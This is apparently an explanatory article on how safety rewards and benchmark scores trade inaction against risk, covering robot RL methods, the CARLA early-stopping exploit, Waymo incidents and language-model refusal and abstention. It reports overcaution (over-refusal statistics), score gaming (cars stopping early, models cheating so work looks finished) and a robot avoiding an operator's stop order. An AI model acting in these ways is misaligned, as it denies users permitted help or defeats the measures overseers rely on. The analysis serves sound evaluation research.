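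Another option is to make the task itself harder in stages. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated safety tasks, this helped in some tasks but not others. A walking robot trained directly on the hardest level of one task became too cautious and left much of its safety allowance unused, while robots transferred from earlier training used more of it. In a goal-reaching task, neither staged training nor transfer worked better than direct training.

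### Rewarding exploration for a while

A designer can also reward the agent for exploring. *Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments* (2020) describes an agent that learned to spin in place to avoid collision penalties and had difficulty unlearning this. The remedy was a reward, which spinning could not earn, for reaching a position some distance from everywhere the agent had already been in that episode.

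The reward for reaching a new position was the same size as the collision penalty, so each new position offset one collision. If the reward were kept after training, the agent would still have a reason to bump into things while covering new ground. The designer can remove the reward once the agent reaches its goal reliably, but then has to check that the agent keeps doing so. Potential-based shaping does not need to be temporary, because it leaves the best policy unchanged.

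### Starting from a competent policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* starts from a cautious policy, called a prior, obtained from a simulator or recorded data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy act as long as the prior could still keep the episode within the cost limit. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then switching to the prior. If the total reaches the limit, the prior takes over.

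Between episodes, SOOPER improves the new policy inside a learned model of the robot's surroundings. A simulated episode ends when the prior would have taken over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. Avoiding a takeover therefore benefits the learner only if it can do better than the prior. The learner also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. This bonus counters a trapped learner's tendency to avoid unfamiliar states, which it rates as bad, and the prior limits the danger of visiting them.

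The team proved that SOOPER meets the safety limit in every episode with high probability. The proof assumes that the prior is safe and that the model reliably estimates its own uncertainty. They also tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, the car roughly doubled its reward over five repeated experiments and met the safety limit throughout.

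Where standing still is harmless, a controller that only brakes could serve as the fallback. The team tested this in a navigation task with the goal shrunk to half its usual size, starting both the braking method and SOOPER from a policy trained on the larger goal. With braking, the robot stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than with SOOPER. Two other learners started from scratch, one with the braking controller as its fallback and the other with the prior. Neither had learned the task after 200 episodes, so a safe fallback did not make up for the lack of a competent starting policy.

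### Updates that keep a task component

A constrained learner usually combines two changes to its policy at each update, one that raises its return and one that lowers its risk. If the two conflict and the risk-lowering change is much larger, the combined update lowers the return. Repeated such updates can leave the agent doing nothing. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) developed an algorithm called CCPO to prevent this.

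Suppose two numbers determine the kerb robot's policy: how readily it sets off and how carefully it checks the traffic. Changing them in the direction (1, 0) raises the return fastest, and the direction (−3, 3) lowers the risk fastest. Adding the two directions gives (−2, 3), so the robot checks more carefully but sets off less readily.

CCPO first checks whether the two directions conflict by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Here that gives 1 × (−3) + 0 × 3 = −3, and a negative result means they conflict. CCPO then removes from each direction the part that works against the other, which leaves (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 3). Adding these with any positive weights gives an update that raises the return and lowers the risk, if the step is small enough. With CCPO's weights, the update is about (0.40, 0.98), so the robot both checks more carefully and sets off more readily.

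Hao and colleagues prove that each such update improves both objectives, but the proof assumes exact directions, and a real learner has to estimate them from samples. An agent that has already stopped moving may collect no evidence that acting improves task performance. Its estimated task direction could then be close to zero, in which case CCPO follows the risk direction alone. It does the same if the two directions are almost exactly opposed. The method therefore seems better at preventing an agent from freezing than at getting a frozen agent to move again.

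In a simulated emergency-braking task with 15 starting positions, CCPO always stopped the car in time, and its driving penalty, which included hard braking, averaged 1.05% above the lowest possible. CPO also stopped in time, but its penalty was 39.44% above the lowest possible. Three other methods failed to stop in time at least once.

Hao and colleagues also tested CCPO in four navigation tasks. The table gives the share of episodes that broke a safety constraint, then the return, for four of the methods. P3O adds a penalty for constraint violations to the objective, and PCRPO, an earlier method, also removes conflicting parts of the two directions.

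| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.9% / 23.7 | 0.5% / 28.6 | 0.3% / 25.1 | 4.5% / 13.9 |
| CPO | 50.2% / 22.4 | 46.9% / 12.7 | 4.8% / 25.7 | 26.1% / 17.7 |
| P3O | 17.4% / 6.8 | 12.6% / 7.8 | 1.8% / 18.2 | 7.3% / 0.6 |
| PCRPO | 42.8% / 22.0 | 11.9% / 24.9 | 16.8% / 8.8 | 6.6% / 15.2 |

In RacecarGoal, P3O had few violations and almost no return, as a stalled agent would. CCPO did much better there, although it earned less than CPO and PCRPO. PCRPO's high violation rate in PointGoal suggests that removing the conflict is not enough. CCPO also measures risk differently, using a number that rises as a violation gets closer, much as the steps-to-cost model does. Hao and colleagues did not test the two parts separately, so either could account for most of the improvement.

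### Why a permanent inaction penalty is a poor cure

A step cost could also get the trapped robot off the kerb. After one collision, the robot estimates the value of crossing at −100, so staying put for 50 steps has to score less than that, which requires a step cost of more than 2. But a step cost that high also raises the highest collision probability the robot will accept for a five-step crossing from 0.0099 to about 0.099.

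This may be harmless on the road where the robot trained, because a skilled robot collides there only once in a thousand crossings. But the robot would also accept the extra risk on more dangerous roads, as it would with the penalty that made up for a bad forecast.

The size of the penalty would also depend on how many collisions the robot happened to have early in training. Two in a row would lower its estimate to −190, so the step cost would have to exceed 3.8, and the robot would then accept a collision probability of about 0.18. The risk that people should bear from a trained robot does not depend on how many accidents it had while learning.

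The original reward already gave a skilled crossing a higher score than staying put, so it did not need to change. If a designer uses a step penalty to get the robot practising, the penalty should be temporary. After removing it, the designer should continue training so that the robot's estimates can adjust, and check that the robot still crosses.

### When accidents in training are cheap

Most of these precautions matter less in simulation, where a collision wastes only computing time. The designer can let an untrained agent crash thousands of times, start with no failure penalty, or reset the agent repeatedly. A permanent per-step penalty is still a problem, because the robot will keep the same tolerance for risk when it leaves the simulator.

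Simulated accidents do not have to be realistic. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trained a robot arm to reach a goal among pillars. In early trials a collision ended the episode, and an arm without a reward term steering it away from the pillars ended up colliding every time. The team therefore let the arm pass through the pillars, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside one. It could then reach the goal after a collision and learn from the rest of the episode. A real arm could not pass through pillars, so a designer would still have to test the finished policy with solid ones.

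A designer can also use accidents that do little harm to prepare an agent to avoid serious ones. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, first trained a safety policy in simulation for at least 2 million steps, starting it in many different situations. They then trained a second policy to reach goals, and the safety policy took over whenever the risk looked too high. The tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart and flying a drone. Doing nothing leads to failure in both, so the agent had to act to stay safe.

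The second stage was also simulated, but the team counted every mistake as if it mattered. The cart made up to 27 mistakes in a run and the drone up to 7, though some runs had none. The safety policy reduced the cart's success rate to about 70%, compared with 98% for a learner without it, while the drone did almost as well as one without it. When the team made the safety policy take over earlier, the cart made no mistakes but reached few of its goals. In the cart's failures, the safety policy had taken over too late, apparently in situations that were rare in its training.

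## Testing for both stalling and unsafe shortcuts

When its safety policy took over early, the simulated cart made no mistakes but reached few of its goals, so a test that counted only mistakes would have given it a perfect result. Similarly, the robot at the kerb has no accidents if it never crosses. Completion rates can be just as misleading. In a thousand attempts, the robot completes 980 crossings if it sets off at once and 988 if it waits for the better gap. These rates are close, but setting off at once causes eight more collisions. If a collision did not end the episode, a reckless robot might even complete every crossing.

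### What to put in the test report

| Measure | What to count | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Episodes in which the agent finishes the task | Stalling |
| Accidents per unit of exposure | Accidents per attempted crossing or per kilometre | Recklessness |
| Time stationary | Share of the episode spent still, and the longest single stop | Stalling, including in episodes the agent finishes |
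| Time-outs | Episodes that end because time runs out | Stalling, pacing or circling |
| Needless waits | Stops during which the agent could safely have moved on | Excessive caution |
| Violations near a deadline | Broken rules by time remaining | Shortcuts under time pressure |

A comparison of two agents can depend on whether collisions are counted per crossing or per time step. The robot that sets off at once has 1.7 times as many collisions per crossing as the one that waits, but five times as many per time step, because the waiting robot spends ten of its 15 steps safely on the kerb. A rate per unit of time therefore makes an agent look safer the longer it stands still. A robot that never crosses has no collision rate per crossing, so the report should list it as having made no attempts.

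The test also needs enough attempts to reveal rare collisions. A robot with a collision probability of 0.012 per crossing has about a 30% chance of making 100 crossings without a collision. To be 95% confident that the probability is below 0.01, a tester would need about 300 crossings in a row without a collision.

To find needless waits in simulation, the tester can copy the state at each long stop and let a competent reference driver take over. The tester has to run many copies, because even the robot's riskier gap is safe 98 times in 100, so one safe crossing proves little. The reference driver should see only what the agent could see, because if a parked van hides the pavement, slowing down is reasonable even when nobody turns out to be behind it.

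Violations may cluster near a deadline because an agent that can still wait has less reason to accept a risky gap. Suppose the kerb robot has no step cost and knows that a gap with a collision probability of 0.001 will open later. Waiting for that gap is worth 8.99, so the robot rejects any riskier one. If it misses the gap and has one last chance to cross, it will accept a probability of up to 0.0099, about ten times as high. An average over the whole episode could hide this change, so the tester should sort violations by the time remaining and repeat the test with different deadlines.

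### Multiplying and adding scores

Benchmarks usually combine several measures into one score, and how they combine them can decide whether an idle agent ranks first or last. Suppose three drivers have the following results out of 100. The multiplied score is completion times safety, divided by 100. The added score weights safety at 90% and completion at 10%.

| Driver | Completion | Safety | Multiplied score | Added score |
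|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Careful | 80 | 90 | 72 | 89 |
| Reckless | 100 | 50 | 50 | 55 |

Multiplying the scores ranks the careful driver first and the idle one last. Adding them with a 90% weight on safety ranks the idle driver first, although a designer might have chosen that weight because safety mattered most. With equal weights, adding would rank the drivers in the same order as multiplying. The idle driver overtakes the reckless one when the weight on safety passes two thirds, and overtakes the careful one when it passes eight ninths.

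Multiplying a progress score by a safety score prevents an agent from scoring well by never starting. It can still reward an agent for stopping partway, as happened on CARLA's public leaderboard.

### Why CARLA changed its score

CARLA's driving score is route completion multiplied by an infraction factor that starts at 1. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, every infraction used to reduce this factor by a fixed proportion. Hitting a pedestrian multiplied it by 0.5, hitting another vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7.

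Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when a car should stop to get the best score. Let *I* be the factor by which a car's infractions typically shrink its score for each kilometre it drives. After a fraction *x* of a route *L* kilometres long, its expected score is roughly

100 · *x* · *I*^(*xL*).

The first part grows in proportion to distance, while the last part shrinks exponentially. The product peaks at −1/ln *I* kilometres, if the route is that long. For their own car, *I* was about 0.43, so the best stopping point was 1.18 km into a route of about 10.3 km. By this formula, the car would score about 4.2 there but only about 0.02 if it finished the route. Finishing a route of that length gives a car its best score only if *I* is at least 0.907.

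Zimmerlin and colleagues programmed the car to stop after 1.5 km. On the validation routes, its score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, while the share of the route it completed fell from 69% to 11%. None of the good entries on the leaderboard had completed more than 18.1% of the route, so they concluded that all of these entries were stopping early in some way, whether or not their designers had intended it.

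CARLA replaced the formula in March 2025. In announcing the change, CARLA acknowledged that participants had been looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their cars. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the infraction factor is

1 / (1 + Σ_*j* *c_j* *n_j*),

where *n_j* is the number of infractions of type *j* and *c_j* is their weight, such as 1 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. If infractions build up steadily, so that the sum would reach *a* by the end of the route, the score after a fraction *x* is 100*x*/(1 + *ax*). This rises with *x* however large *a* is, so a car no longer gains by stopping early just because it drives badly.

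The score still does not define an acceptable level of risk. A car that hits one pedestrian and then finishes scores 50, while one that never starts scores 0, so driving scores higher even when a collision is certain. A car that has completed 90% of its route without an infraction scores 90 if it stops there. Driving on gives a higher expected score if the probability of hitting a pedestrian is below 0.2.

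CARLA also has rules for inaction. It ends the route if the agent takes no action for 180 simulated seconds. Failing to keep up with nearby traffic adds as much as 0.4 to the infraction sum each time the car completes a quarter of the route. Some scenarios can block a car indefinitely, so CARLA releases it after four minutes and adds 0.4 to the sum. If "no action" includes standing still, a car waiting behind such an obstacle could have its route ended before the four minutes are up.

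### How other benchmarks count inaction

The nuPlan simulator scores a driving scene by taking a weighted average and multiplying it by several terms for serious failures (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023, *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*). The average gives a weight of 5 to keeping a safe time to collision, 5 to progress, 4 to obeying the speed limit and 2 to comfort. One multiplier is zero if the car makes less than 20% of the progress a human driver made in the same scene.

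That multiplier reduces the score of a stationary but otherwise perfect car from 11/16, or 69 out of 100, to 0. But a car that makes exactly 20% of the human's progress and is otherwise perfect scores 75, so creeping along can still earn a high score. *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists the weights of a related score with no such multiplier: 5 for time to collision, 5 for progress and 2 for comfort. A stationary car that met every other criterion would score 7/12, or 58.

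A score of 0 in nuPlan does not show which error the car made, because hitting a pedestrian also scores 0. The collision term covers only collisions that are the car's fault, which under Dauner and colleagues' definition excludes being hit from behind. If the car stops for no reason and the one behind runs into it, the stop can lower the score only through the other terms.

In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a car that had to move across three lanes of a motorway within 1 km. They counted an episode as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or drove slower than 15 m/s (54 km/h). Stopping on the motorway therefore counts as unsafe, so a larger safety weight does not make it more attractive. This rule would not make sense at the kerb, where waiting is harmless.

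The experiments measured the share of episodes in which the car reached its lane and the share in which something unsafe happened. In two cases, raising the safety weight did not reduce the unsafe share as expected. The researchers attributed this to the car driving more cautiously and staying on the road longer, which gave unsafe events more time to happen. Hard brakes per kilometre did fall, so a designer could reach opposite conclusions about the same change depending on whether unsafe events were counted per episode or per kilometre.

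### Tracing a trade-off curve

To see how the size of the inaction penalty affects behaviour, the designer can train the agent several times with different penalties, test every version on the same scenarios and plot progress against accidents. For the kerb robot, the plot has only three points, one for each policy. When the per-step penalty is high enough to make the robot cross immediately, it makes less progress and has more accidents than when it waits for the better gap, and it saves only ten steps per trip.

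Varying a penalty can miss useful policies. If the better gap opened after 40 steps, no step cost would make the robot wait for it, so the policy of waiting would never appear on the curve. Sunberg and Kochenderfer note this limitation for any method that adds up weighted objectives. A designer who suspects such a policy exists can program it by hand and add it to the plot.

Schratter, Bouton and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions*, traced curves of this kind for a simulated car that had to watch for pedestrians stepping out from behind obstacles. The planner incurred penalties for collisions, for accelerating or braking, and for driving below 50 km/h, with the speed penalty growing as the car fell further below that speed. They varied the speed and braking penalties and the planner's estimate of how likely a hidden pedestrian was to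 appear. For each combination, they plotted the mean speed and the numbers of collisions and emergency stops.

Settings that made the car faster also led to more collisions and emergency stops. The estimated chance of a hidden pedestrian strongly affected all three measures. A designer who varied only the speed penalty might therefore blame it for slowness caused by a pessimistic estimate.

The team chose the fastest setting that had no collisions. They compared the planner, with and without a separate emergency-braking system, against emergency braking alone.

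| System | Collisions | Emergency stops | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking alone | 3 | 24 | 43.5 km/h |
| Planner alone | 0 | 0 | 30.2 km/h |
| Planner with emergency braking | 0 | 4 | 32.7 km/h |

Adding emergency braking let the car drive slightly faster past obstacles, since it could brake hard if someone appeared. But Schratter and colleagues tuned the planners on the same scenarios they used for the comparison, so the planners might well have had collisions in new scenarios.

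Most of the scenarios came from Euro NCAP, a European car-safety programme whose scenarios all lead to a collision unless the car reacts. Other researchers had objected that an overly cautious car could pass such a test, so the team added three scenarios in which the car did not need to brake, including one with an obstacle and no pedestrian. Both versions of the planner slowed down there, and the test showed by how much.

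### Probe scenarios

Ordinary test routes may contain few situations in which stalling and recklessness are both tempting. A tester can build some deliberately.

| Scenario | Acceptable behaviour | Stalling | Unsafe shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road is permanently blocked | Turn round or call for help | Wait until time runs out | Drive along the pavement |
| No safe route leads to the goal | Stop somewhere safe and report it | Shuttle back and forth without reporting it | Take a dangerous route, or crash to end the episode |
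| A safe gap opens late | Wait, then cross | Stay put after the gap opens | Cross before it opens |
| An operator orders a stop | Stop until released, then carry on | Stay still after release | Avoid the operator or move before release |

CARLA's blocked scenarios do not cover the first case, because the obstacle eventually stops blocking the car. In the second case, the correct completion rate is zero, so averaging it with the other scenarios would lower the score of an agent that behaved properly.

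The late-gap test needs to be run with several different delays. With a step cost of 0.5, the kerb robot waits for a gap that opens after 10 steps, but if the gap opens after 35 steps, it crosses immediately instead of waiting. A tester who tried only the shorter delay would wrongly conclude that the robot waits however long the gap takes to open.

To test how the robot responds to the order to stop, the tester should also run the same route with no operator present. If the robot takes a longer route only when the operator is there, it may have learned to avoid being stopped. A robot that tries to get itself paused would instead approach the operator more often or misbehave more near them.

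### Robotaxis that stalled

Robotaxis have made both kinds of error on public roads. The companies' reward functions are not public, so the events below show what the errors look like in practice but not whether a reward caused them.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve vehicles manually in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports a slightly different figure that officials took from Waymo's data, nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least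 two minutes, though one car could account for several.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes some of the delays to requests for help. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars asked at once that a backlog built up. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross such junctions "more decisively".

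The company also pointed out that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That figure counts completed crossings and does not show how long the other cars stood still. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city how long disabled vehicles had blocked traffic or how many remote operators the company had for each car. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate how long the cars were stationary or check whether Waymo had enough operators to answer the cars' requests.

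### Robotaxis that passed school buses

In the school-bus incidents, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and then set off again too soon, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The cars had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' behaviour, the software sometimes determined that a car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

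The feature discouraged blocking another vehicle, which is one kind of inaction, and it overrode a stop that the law required. An inaction penalty without an exemption for school buses could have the same effect, though the filing does not describe a reward function. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault, and it finished updating the software on 17 November 2025.

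Violations continued after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 cases by late January 2026. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four since the update.

One of the later cases had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car queried a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Changing the car's incentive to wait might not have prevented this,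 because the car had already stopped and requested help.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the update, according to its filing, which Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) summarises. The query will examine whether the update was adequate, and the regulator has not reached a finding. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

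That majority does not show that the update made the cars worse, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the regulator opened its query nearly a year after the update. Waymo's defence has a similar weakness, as it does not give the number of violations per encounter, which is needed to compare the cars with human drivers or the old software with the new. The company told CBS News that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country, and that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year.

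## Refusal and abstention in language models

A language model can refuse a request, answer "I don't know" or give up on a task before finishing it. All three are inaction in the sense used for robots, and the designer can score each too high or too low.

| Form of inaction | Error if scored too kindly | Error if scored too harshly |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | Refusing harmless requests | Helping with harmful ones |
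| Saying "I don't know" | Withholding answers the model could have given | Stating guesses as facts |
| Giving up on a task | Quitting work the model could have finished | Cheating so that the work looks finished |

A language model's refusal differs from a robot's freezing because it is usually a single reply, so the designer scores it once and no step cost builds up. A refusal can itself also do harm, for example when someone asks what to do after an accidental overdose.

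### Helpfulness under a limit on harm

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If people compare responses on a single scale, they have to weigh usefulness against harm in each comparison.

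In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The team trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings. The cost is positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one.

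Ideally, no response would have a positive cost. Because that is hard to guarantee, the team limited the average instead:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + *d* ≤ 0,

where a larger *d* makes the limit stricter. The algorithm enforces this limit with a multiplier, as in the robot tasks. Dai and colleagues point out that a refusal can count as safe while being no help to the user, so refusing plays the same part here as staying on the kerb.

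A robot that stays at the kerb has a cost of zero, but a harmless refusal has a negative cost, which can offset a harmful answer to someone else. If *d* is 0, nine refusals with a cost of −1 each offset one harmful answer with a cost of 9. A limit on the share of harmful responses would not have this loophole.

After three rounds of this training, human evaluators found Alpaca-7B, a small model, more helpful and less harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that the method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a version with a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its response.

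### From hard refusals to safe completions

A model that learns only when to refuse may be too sensitive to how a request is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which fully answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

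Their alternative, safe completion, judges the response instead of the request. Training starts with examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A refusal can earn a high *h* if it offers useful alternatives. A bare refusal may be perfectly safe, but its helpfulness is low and so is its reward. Multiplying the two scores has the same effect as in the driving benchmarks, where a car that never starts scores zero.

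The reward for a good refusal also determines how much risk the model will accept. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 1, but the model cannot tell whether the grader will count it as a severe violation, which would make *s* zero. If the probability of that is *p*, the expected reward is 1 − *p*. A safe refusal that offers good alternatives and has a helpfulness of 0.6 is better when *p* is above 0.4. If the model can only give a bare refusal worth 0.05, a full answer is better unless *p* is above 0.95. The reward never falls below zero, so a severe violation scores no worse than a useless reply.

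Yuan and colleagues compared safe completion with refusal training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled experiment that varied only the safety training, safe completion made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear. On malicious prompts, safety was similar overall, and the safe responses were more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so some of the gain may reflect the kind of refusal that the training rewarded.

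Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, and 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The results were similar when they compared o3 with GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence for the method.

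*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research towards refusals that include an explanation and safer alternatives. Its own method changes what the model's refusals contain, but not which requests the model refuses.

### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing requests that the designer would want the model to answer. Testers measure it with harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a biology question that mentions a virus. Yuan and colleagues included such prompts in a set of 620 about biological risks. In the controlled experiment, safe completion matched refusal training on safety across this set and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

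Developers report the results in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 on requests that break its rules, compared with 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the card also reports how often the model refuses benign requests.

The commentary *claude opus 4 5 model card alignment and safety* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a harmless response rate of 99.78% on harmful requests and a refusal rate of 0.23% on benign ones, compared with refusal rates of 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. These refusal rates are low, but benign requests are far more common than harmful ones. If 1% of a million requests were harmful and the rates held, Opus 4.5 would give 22 harmful responses and refuse about 2,280 benign requests. Test prompts are not a sample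 of ordinary use, so the real numbers could be very different.

The summaries of Anthropic's 2026 system cards describe the balance in words:

- Claude Sonnet 5 (June) refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but, as Anthropic acknowledged, also over-refused more often.
- Claude Opus 5 (July) kept a high harmless response rate and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, according to Anthropic.
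- Claude Opus 5.5 (September) rarely over-refused in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and its harmless response rate in single exchanges was slightly lower than that of Opus 5.

As an agent, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran that test without the extra safeguards it applies in ordinary use.

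Those safeguards include classifiers, separate systems that can block a request much as a safety filter blocks a robot's action. Anthropic said that the classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 would continue to block some benign uses as a safety margin. Users may therefore see more refusals than a test of the model alone would show. Changing how the model is rewarded for refusing would not remove the refusals that come from a classifier.

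### The confidence at which a model should answer

Whether a model should answer a factual question depends on how likely it is to be right. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −*k* and abstaining scores −*a*. If the model's probability of being right is *p*, answering has an expected score of

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) = (1 + *k*)*p* − *k*.

This is higher than −*a* when

*p* > (*k* − *a*)/(1 + *k*).

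The right-hand side is the abstention threshold. The model should answer when its confidence is above the threshold and abstain when it is below.

| Score for abstaining | Threshold if a wrong answer scores −1 | If it scores −3 | If it scores −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.85 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In the first column of thresholds, a penalty of 1 for abstaining makes guessing worthwhile however unlikely the guess is to be right. The same penalty has much less effect when a wrong answer scores −9.

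The model accepts a probability of error of up to (1 + *a*)/(1 + *k*). This limit is equivalent to the kerb robot's indifference point, with *k* as the failure penalty and *a* as the extra step costs of staying put.

A designer who wants to penalise abstention without changing the threshold has to raise the penalty for errors too. For a threshold of *t*, the error penalty must be

*k* = (*t* + *a*)/(1 − *t*).

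At a threshold of 0.9, *k* is 9 if abstaining is free and 14 if it scores −0.5.

### Why benchmarks reward guessing

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations persist partly because most benchmarks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This makes both *k* and *a* 0, so the threshold is 0. Abstaining has no explicit penalty, but a guess might score 1 and can never score less than an abstention.

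Suppose a test has 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and two models can each answer 60 correctly but can only guess at the rest. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about 10 of them right and scores about 70. If each wrong answer scored −1, the model that guessed would score about 40 (70 − 30), and the model that abstained would still score 60.

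Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this all-or-nothing grading. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", but its rubric might still rate that reply below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

They propose telling the model the threshold in each question's instructions. If the threshold is *t*, a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points and abstaining would score 0. This is the formula for *k* above with *a* set to 0. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The preprint prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two thirds.)

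Stating the threshold lets one model do well at every setting, by answering more often when the penalty for errors is low. If the penalty were hidden, a model that often abstains would score better under some penalties, and one that rarely abstains would score better under others. Kalai and colleagues also want this change made to the main benchmarks. They argue that a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence while the best-known leaderboards still rewarded guessing.

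The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. If a model is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 90%, it will answer many questions it should not answer. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can follow a stated threshold reliably. They also acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad and overlooks other ways of showing uncertainty, such as hedging or asking a question. An ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but they consider that impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user.

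Their explanation covers the first stage of training as well as grading. In that stage, a model learns from a large body of text, and some facts in it, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that the model could use to work them out. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training can teach it to abstain on such questions, but all-or-nothing grading discourages that.

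### Training a model to abstain

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of scoring abstentions above wrong answers. The default reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 0.5. The comparison reward gave −1 for both abstentions and errors, which lowers that threshold to 0.

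The training used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the default reward encourages abstaining. With the comparison reward, every response in that group scores −1, so the model learns nothing from it. If the group also contains correct answers, they score highest and the model learns to favour them over abstaining.

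The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, performed on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when it could consult retrieved documents. The shares of correct answers in the −0.5 and +0.5 rows are calculated from the published scores.

| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
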